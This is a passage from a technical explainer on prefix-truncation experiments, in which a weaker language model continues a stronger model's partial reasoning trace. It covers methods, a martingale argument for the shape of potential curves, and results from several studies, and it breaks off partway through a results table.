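# Prefix-truncation experiments: how much of a stronger model's reasoning a weaker model needs to finish a task

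## What the experiment is and how it is run

A prefix-truncation experiment measures how much of a stronger language model's written reasoning a weaker model needs to finish the same task. Researchers have the stronger model solve a problem in writing, cut that text off at successive points, give each partial version to the weaker model, and record how often the weaker model then reaches the right answer. If it usually fails with the first tenth of the text but usually succeeds with the first three tenths, the text between those two cuts presumably supplied something the weaker model could not produce by itself. Researchers use the method to identify what that text supplied.

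### Models, tokens and reasoning traces

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a short word or a fragment of a longer one). Software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Because the draw is usually random, a model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. The experiment is possible because the probabilities depend only on the text so far, not on who wrote it, so a model can continue another model's half-finished argument the same way it continues its own.

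A chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer. Reasoning models are language models trained to write long traces. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues, 2026) describes this training as reinforcement learning that rewards the model for giving a correct final response and for enclosing its reasoning in special markers. The text between the markers is ordinary text. The online explainer *what is reasoning* shows this with gpt-oss, a family of models from OpenAI, where a parser routes the text after a certain marker into a separate stream.

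In the experiment, one model (the provider) writes a reasoning trace, and another (the receiver) has to finish the task from a prefix, which is the part of the trace before the cut. The usual result is a prefix curve, which plots the receiver's accuracy against the share of the trace it was given.

### An example from 1989

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for secondary-school students with whole-number answers, asked in 1989 for the value of √(31·30·29·28 + 1). Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, use the problem to illustrate what a partial trace can do for a reader. It looks forbidding until one sees that

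n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3) + 1 = (n² + 3n + 1)².

Setting m = n² + 3n + 1 makes the identity easy to check. The outer factors n and n+3 multiply to m − 1, and the inner factors n+1 and n+2 multiply to m + 1, so the whole product is m² − 1. For n = 28, the square root m is 28² + 3·28 + 1 = 784 + 84 + 1 = 869.

An experimenter might cut a provider's trace for this problem at an early, middle or late point. The early prefix restates the question and notes that the four numbers are consecutive, so the receiver still has to find the identity. The middle one also states the identity, leaving only arithmetic. The late one runs almost to the end and contains the answer, 869, so the receiver only has to copy it, which is known as answer leakage. If a receiver fails with the early prefix but succeeds with the middle one, this suggests that it could do the arithmetic but could not find the identity.

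That reading is slightly hasty, even in this example. The product is 755,160, and a model that multiplies reliably can add one and look for the square root directly. The root lies between 860 and 870, and it must end in 1 or 9 because 755,161 ends in 1. A receiver that fails without help has also failed at this route. With the identity, it can skip both the multiplication and the search for the root, so the jump in accuracy does not show which of these was the obstacle.

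Bachmann and colleagues took their measurements on later problems. They expected interesting results because the steps of a hard mathematical question differ in difficulty, and some questions become nearly trivial for a person after one hint. If weaker models resemble people in this respect, the prefix curve should rise steeply where the trace gets past the hard step. If the difficulty is spread evenly over the solution, the curve should climb gradually. If the receiver cannot use partial work, its accuracy should stay low until the answer appears. Bachmann and colleagues use the term *potential* for the quantity behind these curves, the probability that a model reaches the correct answer when it continues from a given prefix.

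### The procedure, step by step

**Writing the trace.** In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) paired each of three providers with each of four receivers on three sets of problems: recent AIME questions, the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, and the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic. Each provider solved each problem once, and every receiver worked from that same trace. The providers are stronger in the sense that they are more accurate, but they are not always larger. On the AIME questions the providers scored between 70% and 84% unaided and the receivers between 16% and 46%, yet one receiver, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), is twice the size of two of the providers. The providers also get some problems wrong, so some traces lead to a wrong answer. Unless researchers discard those traces, a receiver that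 follows them faithfully will score close to the provider's accuracy rather than 100%.

The provider's text can be a finished write-up instead of its raw reasoning. For receivers that are not reasoning models, Bachmann and colleagues truncated the clean write-up that a large model, Qwen3-235B, produced after it finished thinking. Such a write-up leaves out the false starts, so a fifth of it may contain considerably more of the solution than a fifth of a raw trace.

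Most studies cut the trace at tenths of its length in tokens, some more strictly than others. Ballon and colleagues cut at the exact token count, even if that falls mid-sentence. In one of their examples, a question about the density of planets, the first tenth ends at "density approx 5", partway through the number 5.5. Cheng and colleagues keep sentences whole when they can. Their program divides the trace into ten consecutive segments as close to equal in length as possible, and cuts between tokens only when a trace has too few sentences.

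Under either rule, the horizontal axis of a prefix curve shows the share of the trace's length, which only roughly matches the share of the work done. One provider may still be restating the question 30% of the way through its trace, when another has already set up the equations. Cheng and colleagues therefore treat the position of a cut as a rough indicator of when information becomes useful.

The researchers then put the prefix into the receiver's own reasoning field, directly after the marker that opens it. This technique, called prefilling, differs from pasting the text into the question with a note that another model wrote it, because nothing in the input marks the text as foreign. When the provider and receiver come from different families, the prefix has to be converted, because the models split text into tokens differently. Ballon and colleagues store the prefix as plain text, let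 the receiver's software split it again, and replace one family's reasoning markers with the other's. (Their transfers between models mostly run from weaker models to stronger ones, but the mechanics are the same.) Conversion doesn't change the prefix's style, so the receiver still has to continue text that it would not have produced. This distribution shift may lower its accuracy for reasons unrelated to the problem.

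One of the two ways to proceed from the cut is to force an answer, which means ending the reasoning there and requiring the receiver to answer at once. Cheng and colleagues do this with a cue of the form "Based on the reasoning so far, the final answer is". Ballon and colleagues insert a sentence saying that time is short and the answer must come from the thinking so far, followed by the marker that ends the reasoning. They got comparable results with the marker alone. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) inserts only text that ends DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and opens an answer field with room for a single token.

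In free continuation, the researchers leave the reasoning open, and the receiver continues from the cut until it finishes or reaches a token limit, which Cheng and colleagues set at 32,768. The researchers then use the same cue to elicit the final answer.

The choice between a forced answer and free continuation affects what a failure shows. If the 1989 problem is cut just after the identity, a receiver forced to answer has to get from the identity to 869 without writing down any intermediate results, while under free continuation it can write out 784 + 84 + 1. The same receiver with the same prefix could easily fail the first test and pass the second, so only a failure under free continuation would be good evidence that the remaining work was beyond it.

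For each prefix, Cheng and colleagues collect five answers from the receiver and count the majority answer as its response, breaking ties at random. On multiple-choice questions, Ballon and colleagues take the answer letter to which the model assigns the highest probability, without sampling. Both rules reduce the receiver's range of possible answers to a single one. A receiver that would be right one time in five contributes a fifth of a point to an average over attempts, but usually nothing under a majority vote.

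The curve starts at the baseline accuracy, which is the receiver's accuracy with no prefix under the same answering rule. The rule must match because comparing a receiver's forced answers halfway through a trace with its ordinary accuracy, when it is free to reason, would mix the effect of the prefix with the effect of forbidding further reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, Ballon and colleagues forced five models to answer with an empty reasoning field and found accuracies of 31% to 42%. With their own complete traces in place, the same models reached 49% to 73%. The baseline is well above zero partly because a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

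### Where the method came from

Truncation was used to study single models before it was used to compare two. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut short a model's own reasoning to test whether its answer depended on that reasoning. They suspected that some chains of thought were post-hoc, meaning that the model's answer was already determined before it wrote them. In their test, called early answering, they kept only the first sentence of the reasoning, then the first two, and so on, and asked the model for its answer each time. If the answer never changed, the later sentences had made no difference to it.

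The model had 175 billion parameters, and its reasoning traces averaged four sentences. By comparison, Bachmann and colleagues say current reasoning models regularly write 128,000 tokens on difficult mathematics. Results varied widely across eight multiple-choice tasks. The chain of thought changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions, and more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

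Later researchers made two changes to turn this into a test of capability. They gave the prefix to a different model, and they counted correct answers, whereas Lanham and colleagues had counted answers that matched the one from the complete trace. The second change matters because counting matches measures how much a model's answers depend on its reasoning, but not whether the reasoning makes them more accurate. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from the Chinese civil service examination, truncation altered the model's answers more than on any other task except algebra, yet the full reasoning raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

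### Why the studies use open-weight models

Nearly all of this research uses open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, because experimenters need to see the provider model's complete reasoning trace and write into the receiver model's reasoning field. The leading commercial services generally allow neither.

Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation page on reasoning in its Claude models, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can get either a summary written by a separate model or no readable reasoning, and the full reasoning is returned only in encrypted form. Claude models from version 4.6 onward also reject any request that supplies the beginning of the model's response, so they cannot serve as receivers by this route. Earlier Claude models reject such requests while their reasoning is switched on. OpenAI also withholds raw reasoning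 and offers an optional summary. Developers can pass encrypted reasoning back to an OpenAI model, but the service discards it when they switch to another model family. OpenAI describes such removals as a safeguard against distillation, the training of one model on another's output. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes similar "thought summaries".

A summary is a poor substitute for a trace. It has its own length and order, so the first 30% of a summary does not correspond to any known portion of the original reasoning. A single sentence may also contain the insight that the provider's model took thousands of tokens to reach. Outsiders could still paste part of a summary into an ordinary question and see whether it helps, but they would be testing how well a model uses a hint.

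Unlike OpenAI's other products, its gpt-oss models give access to their raw chain of thought. *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that this access is for analysis and safety research. Bachmann and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both use gpt-oss-20b as a provider. The receivers in those two studies have between 0.6 billion and 72 billion parameters. For now, only the companies themselves are in a good position to measure whether a leading commercial model would show similar curves when it continues from the trace of a still stronger one.

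## What a prefix curve measures, in mathematical terms

Each point on a prefix curve estimates the receiver's chance of reaching the correct answer from that prefix. The rules of probability determine how this chance behaves when a model continues its own reasoning, but they constrain it much less when another model wrote the prefix. Inferring a missing capability from a jump in the curve requires several further assumptions.

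### Potential and its estimate

In symbols, for a problem x with correct answer y*, the potential that Bachmann and colleagues assign to a prefix c is

pot(c; x) = P(y = y*),

where y is the answer the model reaches when it continues from c. The potential therefore depends on the problem, the prefix and the model that continues, which in a cross-model experiment is the receiver. In reinforcement learning, the same quantity is known as a value function: the expected reward from a given state. Here the state is the text so far, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

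Nobody can calculate the potential exactly, because that would mean adding up the probabilities of every possible continuation. Bachmann and colleagues instead sample N continuations and take the fraction that end correctly:

pot_N(c; x) = (number of correct answers) / N.

They use N = 128. If the true potential is p, the standard error of the measured fraction, which is the typical size of its chance error, is √(p(1−p)/N). This is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.5/√128, or about 0.044. The difference between two neighbouring points on the curve has a standard error of up to about 0.063, because both points are noisy.

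The estimates of potential are precise enough to detect large jumps. Bachmann and colleagues divide each trace into 20 chunks and record an "insight" when one chunk raises the potential by more than 40 percentage points, which sampling noise would almost never produce. Their test for a steadily rising curve is more sensitive to noise. A curve fails if the potential ever drops by more than 10 points from one chunk to the next, and a truly flat curve at 0.5 would fail about two times in three through sampling noise alone.

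More samples would help, but they are expensive. By the formula Bachmann and colleagues give, measuring a single trace of 10,000 tokens at 15 cuts takes 128 × 15 × 10,000 / 2, or 9.6 million tokens. (The division by two reflects that later cuts leave less to write.)

The calculations below apply only to plain averages over attempts. The majority vote that Cheng and colleagues use makes the curve steeper than the underlying potential. If the wrong answers all agree, a vote of five gives the correct answer only 16% of the time when the potential is 0.3, and 84% of the time when it is 0.7.

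### Why potential rises along a model's own correct traces

Bachmann and colleagues prove that, for a model continuing its own reasoning, the potential averaged over the model's own correct traces does not fall when the prefix grows by a token (Proposition 1).

A short proof starts with all of the model's traces, both correct and incorrect. Suppose the model has written part of a trace and its potential is now V. It will write token a next with probability q(a), and its potential will then be V(a). Its chance of success before the draw is the average of its chances after the draw:

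V = Σ q(a) V(a).

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) compares it to a fair game, in which players neither gain nor lose on average. If a model solves a problem on 30% of its attempts, its average potential over all attempts is 0.3 at every token, even though each attempt ends at either 0 or 1. *Commitment Before Realization* (2026) derives the same property for diffusion language models, which fill in masked text over several rounds. Without outside intervention, continuing the process does not raise the expected chance of success.

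Now keep only the correct traces. By Bayes' rule, the probability that token a comes next in a trace that ends correctly is

q⁺(a) = q(a) V(a) / V.

Tokens that lead to a higher potential are thus more common among correct traces than among all traces. The average potential after the next token becomes

Σ q⁺(a) V(a) = Σ q(a) V(a)² / V = V + Var(V(a)) / V,

where Var is the variance of the potential over the model's possible next tokens. A variance cannot be negative, so the average cannot fall. Averaging over all the prefixes that occur in correct traces gives Proposition 1.

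Bachmann and colleagues derive the inequality differently, using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The exact size of the rise comes from *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026), which studies what happens when a model learns to imitate its own successes.

To illustrate the proof with invented numbers, suppose the potential is 0.4 and the model is equally likely to take a step that raises it to 0.6 or one that lowers it to 0.2. The average over all traces stays at 0.4. Three quarters of the correct traces took the better step, so their average is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5. The variance formula gives the same rise, 0.04 / 0.4 = 0.1.

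The other quarter of the correct traces succeeded despite a step that halved the potential. Proposition 1 concerns only the average, so drops like this and the erratic curves they produce don't conflict with it. Bachmann and colleagues expected smooth, rising curves because of their proposition, and they describe the erratic ones they found as going against it.

Three conditions limit the result:

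- The model must continue in the same way as it wrote the trace. Bachmann and colleagues therefore keep the sampling settings fixed and subtract the prefix's length from a total allowance of 32,000 tokens, so that a longer prefix does not buy extra room to think.
- The model must be free to continue. A forced answer interrupts the process that the proof describes.
- The cuts must come at a fixed number of tokens, and most published curves use shares of a trace's length instead.

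Violating the last condition can reverse the direction of the curve. For example, suppose a model begins by choosing with equal probability between a direct route of two steps, which succeeds 80% of the time, and a detour of ten steps, which succeeds 20% of the time. Its potential starts at 0.5, and four fifths of its correct traces take the direct route. After one step, the average potential over correct traces rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If each trace is instead cut at 20% of its length, rounded down to whole steps, the detours keep two steps and have a potential of 0.2, while the direct traces keep none and stay at 0.5. The average then falls to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44. This happens because a trace's length is known only once it is finished, so a cut at a percentage of the length depends on what happens after the cut.

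Russo's formula also shows why researchers need a second model. The potential rises along a model's own correct traces only where its possible next tokens differ in their chances of success, so a step that the model always completes produces no rise. A step that it never completes does not appear in its own traces, so researchers can measure the value of that step only if another model writes it.

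### Why the proof fails when another model wrote the prefix

Let the provider write token a with probability r(a), and let U and U(a) be the provider's own potential before and after that token. V and V(a) remain the receiver's potentials. Among the provider's correct traces, the next token changes the receiver's potential on average by

Σ r(a) · (U(a)/U) · (V(a) − V).

If the provider and the receiver are the same model, this reduces to Var(V(a)) / V, which is never negative. If they differ, neither half of the proof holds. The receiver's potential V is an average over the tokens the receiver would write, so it may not equal the average over the provider's tokens. Selecting correct traces also favours tokens that help the provider, whether or not they help the receiver.

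A receiver might solve a counting problem 30% of the time by working through cases, while the provider solves it 95% of the time using generating functions, a technique that turns counting into algebra. If the receiver is poor at that algebra, a prefix that commits it to generating functions could lower its curve from 0.30 to 0.05, even if every sentence of the prefix is correct. The curve would recover only once the prefix was long enough to include the completed algebra. A falling cross-model curve is therefore consistent with both Proposition 1 and good reasoning by the provider.

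*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) makes a related point about rewarding individual steps during training. It scores a step by how much the step changes the success rate of a separate model, called the prover. In the paper's illustration, a strong prover finishes the problem from either a correct step or an incorrect one, so both steps score zero. A less capable prover succeeds only from the correct step, so the two steps get different scores. A step's progress therefore depends on the model that continues from it, and the same trace can produce quite different curves for two receivers.

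### From a jump to the difficulty of a step

Under favourable conditions, a prefix curve shows both where a hard step is and how likely the receiver is to complete it. In an invented three-step task, the receiver completes the steps with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. It must complete all three and cannot recover from an error, so its accuracy without help is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.072. If an experimenter supplies step 1, the receiver's accuracy rises to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. With two steps supplied it is 0.9, and with all three it is 1.

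Dividing each value by the next one recovers the probabilities: 0.072/0.72 = 0.1, 0.72/0.9 = 0.8 and 0.9/1 = 0.9.

The ratio is a better guide to a step's difficulty than the height of the jump, because the jump is small when another hard step remains. Suppose a task has two steps, and the weaker model gets each right with probability 0.1. Supplying the first step raises its success rate from 0.01 to 0.1, a gain of 9 percentage points, and supplying the second raises it from 0.1 to 1, a gain of 90. The steps are equally hard and each multiplies the success rate by 10, but only the second would count as an insight under the 40-point rule.

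Suppose that the receiver handles unfamiliar text badly, and that any prefix from another model multiplies its chance of success by 0.7. (Later experiments address the size of the real penalty.) The baseline stays the same because it involves no prefix, but the other values shrink, as the second row of this table shows. The third row also assumes that the receiver copies the final answer once the prefix contains all three steps, so the penalty no longer applies at that point.

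| Case | No steps | Step 1 | Steps 1–2 | All steps | Ratio for step 1 | Ratio for step 2 | Ratio for step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.072 | 0.72 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Penalty of 0.7 on any prefix | 0.072 | 0.504 | 0.63 | 0.7 | 0.143 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Same penalty, final answer copied | 0.072 | 0.504 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.143 | 0.8 | 0.63 |

With the penalty, step 1 looks easier than it is, at 0.143 instead of 0.1. The ratio for step 2 is still right because the penalty affects both of its values and cancels. In the second row, the curve ends at 0.7, and an experimenter who knew that the provider's trace was correct could infer the penalty from that and divide it out. Copying removes this clue because the curve then ends at 1, and it makes step 3 look considerably harder than it is. If unfamiliar text cut the receiver's chance to less than a tenth of what it was,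 accuracy would fall when the experimenter supplied step 1, and the curve would hide the hard step altogether.

Sampling noise makes such errors hard to notice on a single problem. With 128 attempts at each point, the ratio for step 1 has a standard error of about 0.03, so 0.143 and 0.1 are barely distinguishable.

### What the inference assumes

The argument from a jump to a missing capability goes roughly as follows. The receiver's accuracy jumps between two cuts, and the text between them completes a certain step. The receiver must therefore have a low chance of completing that step alone, so it lacks the ability the step requires.

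Even without a penalty for unfamiliar text, recovering the chance from the curve, as in the example, requires assuming that there is one path to the solution, the steps are independent, the receiver never backtracks, and the cuts fall between steps.

Hard problems usually have more than one solution. Suppose the receiver from the example, when working alone, takes the provider's route half the time and otherwise uses another method that succeeds 30% of the time. Its baseline becomes 0.186, and the ratio for step 1 becomes 0.186/0.72, or about 0.26. This ratio no longer equals the receiver's chance of completing step 1, because the baseline now includes successes from a method that does not appear in the trace.

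Independence requires that the receiver's chance of completing step 2 not depend on who wrote step 1 or how they wrote it. Providers often state a plan early, and a sentence such as "factor this, then check the small primes" reveals part of the next step. If such a hint in step 1 raised the receiver's chance on step 2 from 0.8 to 0.95, the ratio for step 1 would drop from 0.1 to 0.084, making step 1 look harder and step 2 look easier.

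Reasoning models do backtrack. A receiver that can spot its mistake on step 1 and try up to three times will complete the step with probability 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27, and the curve will reflect this probability. Backtracking can also undo the help from a prefix. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), a study of training with prefixes that the model would be very unlikely to write, speculates that a model can backtrack from such a prefix to roughly the state it would have reached from the problem alone. A receiver that did this would be following its own route again, so its success would reveal little about the supplied steps.

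Experimenters usually cut the reasoning by length, so the segments may not match its steps. If a segment contains two steps, its ratio is the product of their probabilities. A single step may also span several segments and appear on the curve as a gentle slope.

A low estimated chance of completing a step does not show that the receiver is unable to do it, even if the estimate is correct. A receiver that completes a step one time in ten has about a 65% chance of completing it at least once in ten independent attempts. The chance may also be low because the receiver seldom attempts a step it is capable of.

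*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) separates these possibilities by splitting success into access (starting on a given kind of solution) and execution (finishing it). The paper uses Countdown, a puzzle about combining three or four numbers to reach a target, because a program can list every solution. An opening is the first number and operation. To make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, for example, one can open with 4 and a multiplication sign. The 150 test puzzles had about 2.5 workable openings on average, so even this small task violates the assumption of a single path.

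Zhou and Li trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the puzzle and then supplied only an opening, such as "Let me try: 4 *". For openings that the model rarely chose, the rate at which it found a valid solution through that opening rose from 0.018 to 0.212. Most of this increase came from getting the model to begin that way. The prefix contained no calculation, and Zhou and Li checked that it gave no information about which complete solution would follow. Full reasoning prefixes did give such information, which is the independence problem described above.

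The comparison exaggerates what an ordinary prefix curve would show, because it counts only solutions that use the chosen opening and gives a model zero for solving the puzzle another way. The model also usually failed even when given the opening, with a success rate of 0.212, so execution was a limit too. But Zhou and Li also found that this rate had risen from 0.113 between an early and a late stage of training, while the variety of solutions the model found by itself shrank by two thirds. The model had become better at completing solutions from a supplied opening, though it had largely stopped producing those openings itself. For such a model, a large jump in success after a prefix would be a sign of which openings it habitually uses, more than of an inability to solve the problem.

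Text can be necessary even where the curve is flat, as Bachmann and colleagues point out. For example, a long multiplication in the prefix may leave the potential unchanged because the receiver would have done it reliably, even though the receiver would still have had to do it.

### Averages over problems and shares of a trace

Published prefix curves usually average over many problems, and the average can be smooth even when no single problem's curve is. Suppose that for each of ten problems, the receiver always fails before a certain cut and always succeeds from that cut on. If the jumps come at ten different tenths of the trace, the average is a straight line from 0 to 1. It looks as if difficulty were spread evenly through each solution, although every problem has one hard step. In this case the curve describes where the hard steps fall across the set of problems.

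Averaging across problems distorts ratios in the same way. Suppose that on one problem the receiver has a 0.1 chance of completing step 1 and always completes step 2, and that on another problem the chances are reversed. The individual curves are 0.1, 1, 1 and 0.1, 0.1, 1. Their average is 0.1, 0.55, 1, which gives ratios between successive values of 0.18 and 0.55, although the receiver's actual chance on every step is either 0.1 or 1.

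*Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) uses prefixes to adjust the difficulty of training problems, aiming for a success rate near 50%. However, an average of 50% can come from a mix of problems the model always solves and problems it never solves. Beliaev found that success rises almost steadily with the share of the solution supplied, though a longer prefix occasionally fails to help, and that the curves differ widely between problems. The method therefore gives harder problems longer prefixes.

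The sampling in such studies also gives a more precise estimate of the average than of any single problem's curve. To find a starting point, Beliaev measured 512 problems with four attempts each at five prefix lengths. At each length, this estimates the average for those problems to within about one percentage point, but the result for any single problem can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. To find out whether individual curves jump, an experimenter needs many attempts per problem and a separate plot for each.

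The horizontal axis is also a problem, because a prefix's length is only a rough guide to how much of the work it contains. Cheng and colleagues observe that a prefix's usefulness also depends on the form of the answer, the receiver's competence and the answering rule. *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (Wang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) replaces length with surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the receiver assigns to a piece of text. Each prefix ends where a chosen fraction of the solution's total surprisal remains, so prefixes of short and long solutions can be compared.

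Length and surprisal can give very different measures of the same text. Suppose a prefix contains a hundred tokens that restate the question, each of which the receiver would have written with probability 0.99, and one token that names the right substitution, which it would have written with probability 0.01. Using natural logarithms, the hundred tokens have a combined surprisal of about 1, and the single token has a surprisal of 4.6. The restatement is a hundred times as long as the substitution token, but the token has more than four times as much surprisal.

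Surprisal is still an imperfect measure of progress on the problem. An odd turn of phrase is surprising without making the problem easier, and the receiver may easily predict every digit of a necessary calculation. But surprisal depends on the receiver, so text the receiver would have written anyway adds little length along the axis.

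## Experiments in which the weaker model continues the reasoning

When a weaker model is allowed to keep reasoning after the cut, its success rate directly estimates its potential from that prefix. Researchers have run this test on competition mathematics, on a larger set of school and college problems, and, in 2026, on programs that take over half-finished software work. In the simplest case, the provider and receiver are the same model, so switching models cannot explain an irregular curve.

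### Curves along a model's own traces

Bachmann and colleagues at Apple had six models attempt each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems 128 times. They discarded the wrong attempts and any problem that a model always solved, then counted four patterns in the remaining correct traces. A trace has an insight if its potential rises by more than 40 percentage points within one chunk, excluding the last two chunks. Its curve is monotonic if the potential never falls by more than 10 percentage points from one chunk to the next. A tangent is a fall of at least 30 percentage points over any number of chunks. A trace has a late spike if its potential is still below 5% at the second-to-last of the 20 points where it is measured.

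| Feature | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-0.6B (reasoning) | Qwen3-32B (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insight | 40% | 62% | 46% | 37% | 55% | 36% |
| Tangent | 5% | 9.5% | 33% | 40% | 41% | 18% |
| Late spike | 20% | 14% | 6% | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Monotonic | 45% | 42% | 15% | 17% | 15% | 36% |

For every model, fewer than half of the curves are monotonic. Some of this is sampling noise, since a truly flat curve at 0.5 would usually fail the 10-point test. Noise is less likely to explain the tangents, which are falls of 30 points, because 30 points is almost five times the largest standard error of a difference between two points. About two fifths of the traces from Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.1-70B contain a tangent, and all of these traces still ended in the right answer.

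Bachmann and colleagues conclude that reasoning models produce more erratic curves. They attribute this partly to overthinking, in which a model finds the correct answer, discards it and explores a worse approach. The table only weakly supports this conclusion. Qwen3-32B has steadier curves than either Llama model, and Llama-3.1-70B, which is not a reasoning model, has almost as many tangents as Qwen3-0.6B. The model's family appears to matter at least as much as whether it was trained to reason.

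They also take the frequent insights as evidence that most of the difficulty lies in a few key steps. But the number of insights counted depends on where each curve starts. A potential that starts above 0.6 cannot rise 40 points unless it falls first. A problem that a model solves on 120 of its 128 attempts supplies 120 correct traces, all starting at about 0.94, while a problem that it solves twice supplies only two. The strongest models probably have many traces that start this high. On MATH-500, an easier problem set, the share of traces with an insight is lower for all six models, between 19% and 30%. That could mean that easy problems have no single hard step, or just that their curves start too high for a 40-point rise.

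Curves were steadier on HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, where 42% to 73% were monotonic for the three models tested. On the four-option questions of GPQA Diamond, 18% to 19% of the correct traces from two models had a late spike, even after Bachmann and colleagues raised the threshold from 5% to 25% to account for guessing.

### Which steps move the curve

One trace from Qwen2.5-7B contains an insight, a tangent and a rise that is hard to explain. The problem, as described, matches one from AIME 2024 that asks for the smallest sphere that can hold every box with surface area 54 and volume 23. The sphere's diameter must equal the longest diagonal of any such box, so the solver has to maximise x² + y² + z², where x, y and z are the box's side lengths.

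The potential rises steadily while the model sets this up. The model then tries the AM-GM inequality, a standard result that compares the average of several positive numbers with the root of their product. This step is valid but gives only a loose bound, and the potential falls sharply because many continuations from that point fail. In this trace, the model moves on and finds that two sides must be equal, which reduces the problem to a cubic equation, and then solves it. (With the numbers above, the equation is x³ − 27x + 46 = 0 and the root is 2.) Both steps raise the potential, and both would also help a student.

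The last large rise in the potential comes at a simple calculation that the model often gets wrong, although it reliably completes harder arithmetic just before it. Bachmann and colleagues call such a rise a "reasoning jump" to distinguish it from an insight. In another Qwen2.5 trace, the potential hardly changes while the model derives a system of two equations and solves for the first unknown. The potential then rises steeply when the model substitutes that value to get the second unknown, which most people would consider the easy part.

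In a third trace, the potential rises when the model states that the binary representation of a number gives the exponents it needs. It rises again at the word "corresponding". Without that word, the model tends to continue with unnecessary calculations and arrive at wrong values. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that the word prompts the model to write the values down. If so, it works like the openings that Zhou and Li supplied in Countdown, which contained none of the calculation but raised the success rate.

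These examples show that, even with only one model involved, a jump marks only where that model tends to fail. A researcher has to read the text there to find out whether the cause is a missing idea, unreliable arithmetic or a habit of continuing too long.

Late spikes are a particular problem for the cross-model test. In one trace, the potential stays flat through a long stretch of work that looks relevant, and the model then gives the correct answer, 80, which doesn't follow from anything it wrote. Bachmann and colleagues attribute most late spikes to lucky guesses of this kind. If an experimenter gave such a trace to a weaker model, the curve would probably stay flat and then jump once the prefix contained the answer, just as it would if the problem's hard step came last.

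### The first fifth of a stronger model's trace

Bachmann and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B partial reasoning traces from Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025. In a second test, on AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B continued the clean write-up that Qwen3-235B produced after its reasoning. Average accuracy rose quickly in both tests and was clearly higher after 20% of the text. Qwen3-0.6B gained from both models' traces, but more from those of Qwen3-32B, which is in the same model family.

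The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that as little as 20% of a trace can "unlock" problems that were previously "unsolvable" for the weaker model. The published evidence is a plot of average accuracy, which cannot establish this. Suppose the weaker model's average over 30 problems rises from 10% to 20%. The plot would look the same whether three problems went from never solved to always solved, or fifteen problems went from being solved 20% of the time to 40% while the other fifteen did not change.

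Deciding between these would require the receiver's success rate on each problem, with and without the prefix, which Bachmann and colleagues do not publish. Other researchers, who tested unsolved problems separately, found the opposite. Even if the receiver failed every attempt at a problem, that would not prove the problem unsolvable for it, because a model with a 2.3% chance of success per attempt still has about a one in twenty chance of failing 128 times in a row.

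They also do not report how often the first fifth of a trace already contains the final answer. This could well happen in the raw traces, because a reasoning model may reach an answer early and spend the rest of the trace checking it. It is less likely in the write-ups, which presumably proceed in order. The two tests differ in their problems, receivers and providers as well as in the kind of text, so comparing their curves does not show how much the clean text helped.

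The plots do show that a very small model kept its original accuracy and then improved while continuing text from a much larger one, even when the larger model came from another company. On average, the content of the prefix outweighed any harm from the unfamiliar text. The advantage of the same-family provider is harder to interpret, because Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b differ in size, accuracy and trace length as well as in family.

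### Same-family and cross-family pairs

A better test of the family effect gives each receiver one provider from its own family and one from another. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning Relay* with Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models, using the 5,000 test problems of MATH, a collection of high-school and college-level questions. The providers were Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-70B, and the receivers were Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.1-8B.

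They placed the cuts by log-probability instead of length. The log-probabilities that the provider assigned to its own tokens add up to a total for the whole trace, and the cuts fall where the running sum reaches 25%, 50% and 75% of that total. This is a cut by surprisal, but by the provider's surprisal, whereas Wang and colleagues use the receiver's. The 25% cut may therefore come well before or after a quarter of the text. (The printed formula has a slip. Log-probabilities are negative, so the condition as written already holds at the first token, and all three cuts would coincide. Since the results differ from cut to cut, the program presumably compared absolute values.)

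Lu and colleagues put the partial solution in the user's message, directly after the question, instead of prefilling the receiver's response. They also asked for numbered steps. The receiver could therefore start again from step 1 and use the provider's text as a hint. It produced one completion for each prefix. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers.

| Provider | Receiver | Receiver alone | 25% cut | 50% cut | 75% cut | Provider alone |
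|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-1B | 36.28 | 41.76 | 49.86 | 55.26 | 68.06 |
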